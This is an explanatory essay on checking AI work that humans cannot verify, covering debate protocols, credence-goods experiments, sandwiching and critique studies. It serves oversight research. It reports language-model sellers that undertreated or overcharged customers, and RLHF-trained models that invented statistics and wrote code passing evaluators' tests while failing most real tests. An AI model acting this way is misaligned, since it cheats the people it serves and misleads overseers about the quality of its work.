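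A longer exchange can also settle a dispute about more material than the judge could read. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 lines and Alice claims they add up to 500,300, but Bob knows the true total is 500,000. The judge asks Alice for the subtotals of the first 512 lines and the last 512. These must add up to 500,300, so at least one of them is wrong. Say Alice gives the first correctly as 240,000 and the second as 260,300, which is 300 too high. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to split it into two blocks of 256 lines and give a subtotal for each. They continue in this way until, after ten halvings, Alice has given a false figure for a single line, perhaps 812 where the ledger has 512. The judge checks that line in the ledger and rules for Bob.

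The judge has done ten additions and read one line. A ledger of about a million lines would take twenty additions. If Alice had told the truth, all her subtotals would have been right, and the dispute would have ended at a line that matched her figure no matter where Bob pointed.

Irving and colleagues use this procedure to count prime numbers. About 10³⁰ whole numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰, but a hundred halvings reduce a dispute about how many of them are prime to a dispute about one number, which the judge can test. Their general result concerns PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomially growing memory, even if the time needed grows exponentially. PSPACE includes all of NP, the negative answers that lack short certificates, and perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. They show that for any question in PSPACE, a debate of polynomial length before a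 suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer if both sides play optimally.

In theory, the judge of a debate needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), there are two debaters. Alice writes out an entire computation, and Bob gives the location of one faulty step. If the computation has 1,024 elementary steps, the judge reads ten bits (zeros or ones) for the location and three more to check the step. For a million steps, the total would be 23 bits. The paper proves that this logarithmic amount of reading is enough for any question that an efficient debate can decide.

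These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and rest the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether that claim holds in a given setting. The debaters must be about equally strong, or one may tell lies that the other can't refute. The decisive fact must also be open to inspection, since two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if it stays hidden.

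Checking is also difficult when the work involves chance. If Alice simulates a process with random steps, such as a year of customer demand, she can choose the results so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob then can't point to any single step as faulty.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob found the wrong half of the ledger because he could add it up himself. For some arguments, he has no feasible way to check the parts himself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into blocks and claims that no block contains one. A fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that the number has factors without showing what they are, so both debaters know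 that at least one of Alice's claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to say which. If it has 600 digits, he would have to choose the half of the range that contains a factor about a thousand times, and guessing each time would be hopeless.

This is an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can locate the flaw even when both know there is one. The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists there is a flaw, since he could say the same about a sound argument. In this example she could run the fast test herself, but most questions have no such test. The recommendation to settle, for instance, might rest on 300 small judgments about contracts and emails. An opposing system might have good reason to think the company would win in court and still be unable to say which of the 300 is mistaken. The problem arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in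 2020.

One answer, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can no longer argue that a 600-digit number is prime by ruling out every possible factor, because the list would be too long to write. Under these rules the honest side can win with only slightly more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is.

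That fixed number can be very large when people disagree with one another. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. For a disputed study, Alice states the probability that a human rater would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of votes grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small shifts in raters' opinions can affect the final result. With the paper's constants, even K = 1 requires about 20 million votes, but the theorem describes how the number of votes grows and isn't a practical estimate of how many are needed.

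A more basic restriction is that a person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when no such argument exists and what happens when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

The 2025 prover-estimator procedure again lets Alice break her argument down gradually. Bob estimates the probability that each of her subclaims is true, which is easier than finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this within that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true while maintaining that they are not all true. Alice can't gain much by disputing any one estimate, because she doesn't know which claim is false either.

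Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable estimates always exist and that Bob can compute them with moderately more effort than Alice. If training reaches the game's equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided she can break them into subclaims whose answers she knows and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts change its conclusion only slightly. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority stands even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong. Mathematical proofs and the ledger total are much less stable. A single wrong line changes the total, for example. For mathematical subclaims, the paper suggests using a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formally written proof.

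The procedure rejects correct arguments that are unstable, so the judge may lose good work, but instability doesn't lead her to accept bad work. The other limits are more worrying. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not any single verdict. The bound on Bob's effort rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim that Alice may make at once. The proof builds Bob's strategy from correct answers that nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

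### Doing without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having what a real contest requires: two equally able and properly motivated systems, one of which tells the truth. Interactive proofs, which cryptographers have long studied, need only one powerful system, which convinces a weak checker by answering its questions. But the classical versions require a mathematically exact task, and their main theorems fail when the task depends on human judgment, which nobody can write out as a program.

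Chen and colleagues have a version that works for results that a few wrong answers wouldn't change. If a result would stay the same even if 1 percent of the human judgments behind it changed, the checker can test a sample of those judgments. In the most efficient version, the sample size depends on that percentage, not on the total number of judgments. No such method can work for every task, because when a result depends on every judgment, the checker has to check them all.

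A legal contract may well be a task of the second kind. The 2023 debate paper mentions misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against random slips but doesn't make a contract robust in their sense. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still reverse the verdict on an important clause if all three fall on it.

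In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the checker is a person who makes mistakes. An organiser reviews a conference schedule written by a language model. She lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks requirements drawn at random. A schedule that breaks one of 100 requirements has a 99 percent chance of passing each check. Under the paper's rule, she needs 299 successful checks to keep the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5 percent, whereas going through the whole list would take 100 checks.

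Her own mistakes make the review less reliable. If she carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time, she needs 302 checks, and the chance that a sound schedule passes them all falls from 100 percent to about 5 percent, because a single mistake can make her reject it.

Random checks do much better on the multiplication of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so the same organiser would need only five checks to catch one at least 95 percent of the time. Random checking is therefore most useful when one mistake affects much of what the checker might look at. When a mistake affects only one line, as in the schedule, the organiser gains far more from an opponent who knows where to look.

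The 99 percent figure is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models in both roles, so their results can't show how often people make mistakes.

### From proofs to ordinary work

A certificate shows that an answer meets the stated condition, but that condition may not be what the principal wants. An agent asked to find two whole numbers whose product is 8,051 could answer 1 × 8,051. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 closes this loophole, but ordinary work has more of them. A conference schedule can satisfy every listed requirement and still put the two most popular talks at the same hour. If the manager checks only that every old record has an identical copy in the new database, she will accept a database with two copies of each, and her customers might get two bills.

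Formal language does not remove this gap. Zhang and colleagues limit their model to claims that are definitely true or false, and note that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim behind it. Someone still has to judge whether the specification captures what the principal wants. A more capable agent might make this harder, since it could find ways to meet the specification that nobody thought to exclude.

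Debate depends less on a complete specification because the judge can use her own judgment, but she has to be right about the last step. In the ledger dispute, that step is reading a number. In a dispute about the legal memorandum, it might be deciding whether a particular email gave up the company's right to damages, which the manager can't do. Irving and colleagues note that a judge can sometimes check an inference without understanding its terms. If both sides agree that every object of a certain kind is unique and that this object is of that kind, she can conclude that it is unique. The researchers expect readers to be uneasy about relying on this, and experiments are needed to find out whether real judges can do it.

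A few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage when AI systems learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from her decisions. In one example, debaters who cooperate make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, however many questions they face, but may do no better than guessing if a third of the verdicts are wrong. Each wrong verdict can add a number of mistakes proportional to the number the debaters would make with a perfect judge, whereas each wrong label in ordinary learning from labelled examples adds roughly one mistake in the long run.

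Lechner and colleagues also question the debate theorems' assumption that an AI system's advantage lies mainly in computation. They think the system has more likely learned facts about the world that people have not. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably succeeds because it has learned which patterns occur in nature, not because it can solve the hardest cases of the underlying mathematical problem.

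Knowledge of this kind may come without a certificate. Suppose the demand forecast is good because the agent has learned from the sales of thousands of similar products. A debate about it might end with the claim that such products sell poorly in their second year. If the company has the sales records, the debaters can quote them and narrow the dispute, as they did with the ledger. If the agent absorbed the pattern in training and nobody can retrieve the data, the manager can't check the claim, just as the judge who never sees the coin can't check how it landed.

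Even where a winning honest strategy exists, the debaters may not learn it. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, each debater's strategy is optimal by the usual standard of minimising its losses in the worst case. In one case out of four, Alice still starts with the wrong answer and keeps it forever, because Bob never raises the objection that would expose it. He has no reason to by that standard, since in the worst case he loses every round whatever he does. If the standard instead doesn't count losses to arguments that no one could refute, Bob raises the objection and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

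The better standard does not always help. In another example, opposing debaters who follow it can be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more study. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and a principal can't assume that an agent whose aims may differ from hers has that goal. Irving and colleagues kept the two sides opposed because systems that share a reward could agree on the same lie.

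## How clients fare with human experts they cannot check

Much of the work people buy from doctors, lawyers and mechanics comes with no certificate and no opposing expert to point out its flaws. Economists call such services credence goods, and they have run experiments on these markets to find out how often the better-informed sellers cheat and what stops them.

A seller can cheat in three ways. A mechanic undertreats a customer if he patches a radiator that needs replacing, overtreats her if he replaces a radiator that needed only a new gasket, and overcharges her if he fits the gasket but bills for a radiator. Overcharging, at least at first, only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, while undertreatment wastes it, because the customer pays and still has a broken car.

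### A market in the laboratory

In a 2011 experiment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter had 936 students play sellers and customers in groups of eight for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knew which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while a major treatment cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer. Sellers posted their prices in advance, and a customer who didn't like the prices could stay out and keep 1.6 points.

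The most common prices were 6 points for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. The minor treatment costs the seller 2 points to provide and the major one costs 6, so a seller who properly treats a big problem at these prices earns 2 points. If he provides the minor treatment but bills for the major one, he earns 6 and the customer loses 8.

The researchers varied four possible protections. Under liability, the software forced sellers to solve the problem. Under verifiability, sellers could bill only for the treatment they had provided. Under reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and under competition, they could choose among four sellers. Combining these gave 16 versions of the market. The table shows the efficiency of each, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved. A market with no trade would score 0.

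| Rule | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Verifiability | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Liability and verifiability | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without any protection, sellers undertreated 53 percent of the customers who had a big problem, and customers averaged 1.00 point a round, less than they would have earned by staying out.

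Standard theory had predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A customer who can see which treatment she got still doesn't know whether she needed it, but sellers can reassure her by setting prices that earn them the same margin on both treatments. The minor treatment costs the seller 2 points and the major one 6, so prices of 6 and 10 give a margin of 4 on each. When verifiability was the only constraint, sellers chose equal margins about 4 percent of the time. At prices of 6 and 8, the minor treatment earns a seller 4 points and the major one only 2, so the seller still gains by giving the minor treatment to a customer who needs the major one.

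Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but without liability many of them still got too little treatment. When no rule applied, reputation alone reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent but did not significantly improve efficiency. Customers learned slowly, partly because the minor treatment does fix a small problem, so a customer with a small problem could not tell that her seller would have cheated her on a big one.

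Some sellers were honest anyway. In the market with no protection, 27 percent of them provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability works. The software enforced it perfectly, and customers could tell from their points whether the seller had solved the problem. Someone with a legal dispute usually has neither advantage. The sellers also received a free and faultless diagnosis, so the results cover dishonesty but not mistakes. And because the sellers had more information than their customers but no more ability, the experiment captures only part of a capability gap.

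### What the client's own knowledge is worth

Field experiments test real sellers who don't know that they are taking part. *Credence goods in the literature*, a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), describes one on taxis in Athens, published by Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in 2013. Research assistants took 348 rides, each in one of three roles. Some gave their destination in Greek, as a local would. Others did the same but mentioned that they didn't know the city. The rest gave their destination and mentioned that they didn't know the city, but in English.

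Drivers took out-of-town Greeks and English speakers on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. The rate of overcharging was 22 percent for the English speakers, who seemed not to know the Greek tariff system, and 6 percent for passengers who seemed to know it. Knowing the tariffs therefore protected out-of-town Greeks fairly well from false surcharges, but not from detours.

Comparing clients who are themselves experts with ordinary clients measures the value of knowledge more directly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. Knowledge may not explain all of the difference, since doctors may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, or their colleagues may take more care with them. Even if it does, the figures suggest that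 informed patients would still have had about three of every four operations that ordinary patients had.

In a Swiss experiment on dentists, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 practices, and 50 recommended treatment. Dentists recommended it more often when he appeared to have low social status.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) found in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* that a little knowledge can cost the client money. They loosened the memory modules in otherwise perfect laptops, so that the laptops beeped and wouldn't start, and sent them to repair shops in five German cities. A technician who opens the case can see the fault and push the modules back in, but a customer who looks up the beeps online finds two possible causes, the memory or the main board, and the main board would cost more to repair.

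Customers who offered no diagnosis paid €38 on average. Those who correctly suggested that the memory was faulty paid €45, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who wrongly suggested the main board paid €67, excluding one bill of €450. A wrong guess shouldn't have made the job longer, and 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said it would not or probably would not. Customers who named a price limit instead of a cause fared no better. Those who set a limit of €50 paid €47 on average, with about a third of the shops charging more than the limit, and those who set a limit of €200 paid €87.

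The customer can't tell whether her guess is right. If she is right half the time, she will pay about €56 on average, €18 more than if she had kept quiet. But this fault was very easy to diagnose. With a harder one, the customer's information might save the technician some work.

A model by Hyndman and Ozerturk gives one explanation for the higher prices. In the model, sellers most often cheat customers who have reason to expect a serious problem, because these customers are the most willing to accept an expensive recommendation. A 2016 laboratory experiment found the same pattern.

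### Ratings, second opinions and separate diagnosis

Clients who can't judge the work may still be able to judge the seller by its reviews. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 Berlin shops with at least three online reviews. Shops rated below the median charged €60 on average and those rated above it charged €43, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

It is a little surprising that computer repair shops with better reviews charged less, since customers can't tell whether a shop has cheated them. The reviews were mostly about whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards. In these shops, friendliness and successful repairs evidently went together with fair prices, so the reviews helped customers avoid being overcharged. But among reviews that Yelp itself considered less reliable, better ratings went with higher prices.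 Other evidence on reputation is weaker still. A 2012 study of car mechanics by Schneider found hardly any sign that concern for reputation affected their behaviour.

Telling experts about a second opinion has also done little to make them more honest. In the Swiss dental experiment, the patient told some dentists that he had posted his X-ray on a website where other dentists give free advice. They recommended needless treatment only slightly less often, and the difference could have been chance. In German computer shops, customers who mentioned that another expert had already looked at the machine got neither better repairs nor lower prices. A seller may reason that someone who has already made two visits is unlikely to make a third. Neither experiment tested whether a customer with two answers makes a better choice, which is the more relevant question for a manager with two legal memoranda.

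Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the incentive to overtreat. A doctor who doesn't sell drugs gains nothing by prescribing too many. Some of the evidence comes from places where doctors do both. In Japan, where doctors often both prescribe and dispense, a 2007 study by Iizuka found that the profit on each drug influenced what doctors prescribed. In the United States, doctors who weren't radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves.

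Separating diagnosis from treatment is wasteful when a second expert must repeat much of the first one's work. This is a minor problem for prescriptions but a serious one for car repair and surgery, where whoever has opened up the engine or the patient is best placed to finish the job. The diagnosing expert may also have little reason to work hard. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2018 model by Bester and Dahm in which separation can still give the best outcome when the client sees neither the effort behind the diagnosis nor its result.

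### Honesty without enforcement

Clients often rely on a professional's conscience, and experiments suggest that they are partly right to do so. In one laboratory study, medical students gave more weight to patients' interests than other students did. In another experiment, sellers who had made a non-binding promise to the customer cheated less. But belonging to a trade doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Car mechanics who played a version of the laboratory game supplied more unnecessary services than other participants, possibly out of habits learned in training.

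In a 2014 model by Fong and colleagues, the presence of some honest experts makes clients more willing to accept expensive recommendations in general. A dishonest expert can then charge more for the same deception.

### Language models in the same market

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) put a language model into the laboratory market with the same costs and odds. Four sellers competed for four human customers in a single round. The sellers were either people recruited online or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which played for a human owner.

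With no rule in force, the market reached an efficiency of 0.61 with human sellers and 0.37 to 0.38 with the model. Erlei counts what customers keep by staying out as part of the market's income, so a market without trade would score about 0.27. Above that baseline, the human sellers achieved nearly half of the possible gains and the model about 15 percent. Two thirds of customers were willing to buy from a person, and 44 to 50 percent from the model. Verifiability did little to close the gap. Under liability, both markets reached an efficiency of about 0.84.

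The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because Erlei instructed it to care only about its owner's earnings, and the human sellers had no such instruction. The model still cheated often in a separate simulation where it had no stated objective. The human sellers were also unusually honest. About 30 percent intended to cheat at least one customer, far fewer than the 2011 results would suggest, so the human benchmark depends heavily on who takes part and how.

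Erlei then let human sellers hand their prices and treatments over to the model, and most did. In some versions they could choose its objective from a list. Many chose their own earnings, many others chose the total earnings of seller and customer, and about a fifth chose fairness between the two. When customers could see these choices, efficiency with no rule in force rose to 0.74, compared with 0.51 or 0.52 when the objective was hidden or always selfish. The selfish model attracted 53 percent of customers when its objective was hidden, probably because its prices were lower, but 11 percent when they could see the objective.

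Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, for the customers as well as the sellers. It played all eight parts, for either one round or 16. In single rounds, customers mostly stayed out of the market unless the sellers were liable or aimed to maximise total earnings. Over 16 rounds, the sellers cut their prices and nearly all customers entered, but the sellers' honesty depended almost entirely on their objective. The table shows how often sellers undertreated big problems in the 16-round game with no rule in force, compared with the students of 2011.

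| Seller | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Students (2011) | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total earnings | 6% | 3% |

The model was a poor representative for customers. It responded to price levels but not to what the margins implied about the seller's incentives, and it returned to sellers who had cheated it. When the sellers were selfish and recognisable, the four customers in a group earned a total of 55 points over the game, compared with the 102 they would have had by staying out of the market. When the sellers had no stated objective, recognising them raised the customers' earnings from 103 to 184. Each figure is an average over only 15 simulated markets, and it is hard to see a consistent effect of reputation.

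This paper's efficiency figures warrant some caution. If half of all problems are big and every customer with a big problem gets the minor treatment, efficiency can't exceed 0.32. The paper reports 0.50 for selfish sellers who undertreated everyone, which would require well over half of the customers to have had small problems. The undertreatment rates don't depend on that calculation.

A generous objective has its own problems. GPT-5.1 sellers that aimed at total earnings set prices so low that they lost money, which no company could sustain for long. The wording of the objective also matters. Overcharging doesn't change total earnings, because one side gains what the other loses, and Claude overcharged 92 percent of the time under liability when given the total-earnings objective. With the fairness objective, it charged the honest price 98 percent of the time under liability but undertreated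 half of the big problems under verifiability.

### Which protections carry over to AI agents

Liability works only if the client has someone to sue, which for an AI agent would be the company that sells or runs it. As with a vendor's guarantee, the client must also prove that the work failed, so liability protects the manager better on the migration than on the legal memorandum. Even with liability, the rate of overcharging in the 2011 market was 75 percent when customers couldn't verify the treatment, and a company that bills by the token would have the same opportunity to overcharge.

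In the laboratory experiments, verifiability meant knowing what the seller had done. An agent's log offers a manager similar information, but the experiments give little reason to expect that it would help much on its own. The log can show her that the agent searched 2,000 pages of contracts, but not whether the case needed 200 or 20,000.

Reputation works only if clients can go elsewhere and can judge at least part of what they get. It can work for AI agents whether or not they feel shame, because their sellers lose customers when the work is bad. One model may serve millions of people, so its record could build up much faster than a mechanic's, though an update can change the model without changing its name. The Berlin result may not carry over to AI agents, because it depended on friendly shops also being fair, and a developer can train a system to be friendly without making its work better.

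Separating diagnosis from treatment requires only an adviser who gains nothing from the sale, not a threat. The manager could ask one company's system what the migration requires and hire another company to do it. Separation is expensive in car repair because it duplicates effort, but that might matter less here, since a second system can read the same files in minutes. Separation removes only the motive to mislead, so an adviser with no stake in the answer can still be wrong. A second opinion can catch such mistakes if the second system doesn't make the same ones.

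The nearest equivalent to a professional's conscience is the objective that the developer or owner gives the model. In the experiments with language models, the objective had the largest effect on fraud, and it worked without anyone suing or replacing the agent. Customers benefited from seeing the objective because the researchers guaranteed that it was the real one and the model mostly acted on it. In an ordinary market, the client would have to take both on trust. With no rule in force, Erlei's sellers earned the most when a selfish objective stayed hidden, so a dishonest company would have good reason to advertise a generous one. An independent inspector would need to confirm the objectives that companies disclose, and there would need to be a penalty for lying about them.

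## Experiments in which people judge stronger AI systems

To measure how well people judge work they couldn't do themselves, researchers need to know the right answer when the judges don't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the AI system is more capable than the judges but less capable than a group of experts. The judges evaluate the system's work with some form of AI help, and the researchers score their verdicts against the experts' answers.

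For example, lawyers could mark the mistakes in the memorandum about the supplier. Researchers could then give 100 managers an unmarked copy, give half of them an AI assistant as well, and ask each manager to find the mistakes. If the managers with the assistant found more, the assistant would have helped, even though no manager could have done the lawyers' marking alone. In practice, researchers often use an answer key instead of experts, such as a list of mistakes that someone planted.

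### Critiques of summaries and code

Some early experiments gave judges AI-written critiques, which point out faults in the work being judged. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to find faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Another worker had planted and recorded a fault in some of the summaries. Reviewers working alone found the planted fault 27 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those who also saw up to eight critiques from a language model.

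Critiques could also lead reviewers to make false complaints, so the workers who had planted the faults checked the reviewers' complaints. They judged 71 percent of the complaints made with AI help to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those made without it. Reviewers with critiques therefore found more real faults without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But they still missed more than half of the planted faults, even with no time limit.

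This experiment involved little or no capability gap, since the model's critiques were less helpful than ones written by people. The results for larger models are more relevant. As models got larger, the share of their summaries in which reviewers found faults fell, but the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this trend would last. They also found that a model could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to show a person the flaw, and larger models were not clearly better in this respect. If a manager's AI critic rated the legal memorandum poor but named no fault, she couldn't check whether the rating was right.

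Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes by language models, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in parts of ChatGPT's training data that people had rated "flawless".

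The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to weed out false alarms. A programmer can usually check an alleged bug quickly, but the manager might not be able to tell an invented legal objection from a real one.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems to produce output people approve of. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings, and the developer trains the system to get high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the system more accurate or only more convincing.

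In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes with the passage, which would have taken perhaps 15 minutes to read in full. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers (false acceptance) on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

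| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

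The trained model made up statistics that sounded authoritative, and it contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones tended to pass the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3 percent of the full set. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to use in the programming training, so they instead rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs in a pilot study.

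Later work has not confirmed these results and casts doubt on the question-answering part. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage so short that in about 87 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing.

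Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the training score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would wrongly accept the corrected model's answers. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the original experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

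*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common outside the largest AI companies. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long references either.

Whatever caused the model's behaviour, the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after it was trained. It is less clear whether ordinary training has this effect. The corrected run suggests that a model learns to answer correctly when it has the information to do so and the score rewards correct answers. The original run may still fairly represent training on credence goods, but it can't show how much of today's training is like that.

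### Debate about facts the judge lacks

Evaluators in the Wen experiment heard only one side, whereas in a debate an opponent can point out an invented statistic. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 tested debate with judges who answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the adviser.

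*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate outperformed consultancy in the 2023 experiment. In the 2024 experiment, judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Earlier experiments with short debates had found no benefit. However, hiding a text from judges only partly substitutes for a capability gap, because a judge could close the gap by reading the text.

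In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already had opinions on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged claims about the disease as true or false before and after a three-round exchange with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The debaters and the consultant were all copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and the consultant argued for the correct answer about half the time.

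Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Participants with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which is described as possibly due to chance in the text but as significant in a figure caption. In the conference version, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

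The consultancy average combines two very different results. Based on the paper's counts, participants reached the right answer 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. After a debate, they were right 70 percent of the time.

However, most agents worth using are wrong less than half of the time. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and that people respond to debates and consultants as they did in this experiment. With debate, a judge would accept about 3 of the 10 wrong answers, compared with 6 under consultancy. But she would reject 27 of the 90 right answers, compared with 14 under consultancy. Judges would be more accurate overall with consultancy if the agent is right more than about 70 percent of the time. So debate is worth using with a good agent only if accepting a wrong answer is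 much worse than rejecting a right one.

Debate also made participants' confidence more realistic, but not enough to be very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

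### A larger study from 2026

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 human judgements under five conditions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerns whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

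Each judge picked a statement, read a debate and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy condition, the judge questioned a single copy of the model instead. Some judges then discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models. The researchers produced the last two rows of the table by combining individual judges' answers into group votes, not by running separate experiments. They either counted the answers equally or gave more weight to confident judges.

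| Condition | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
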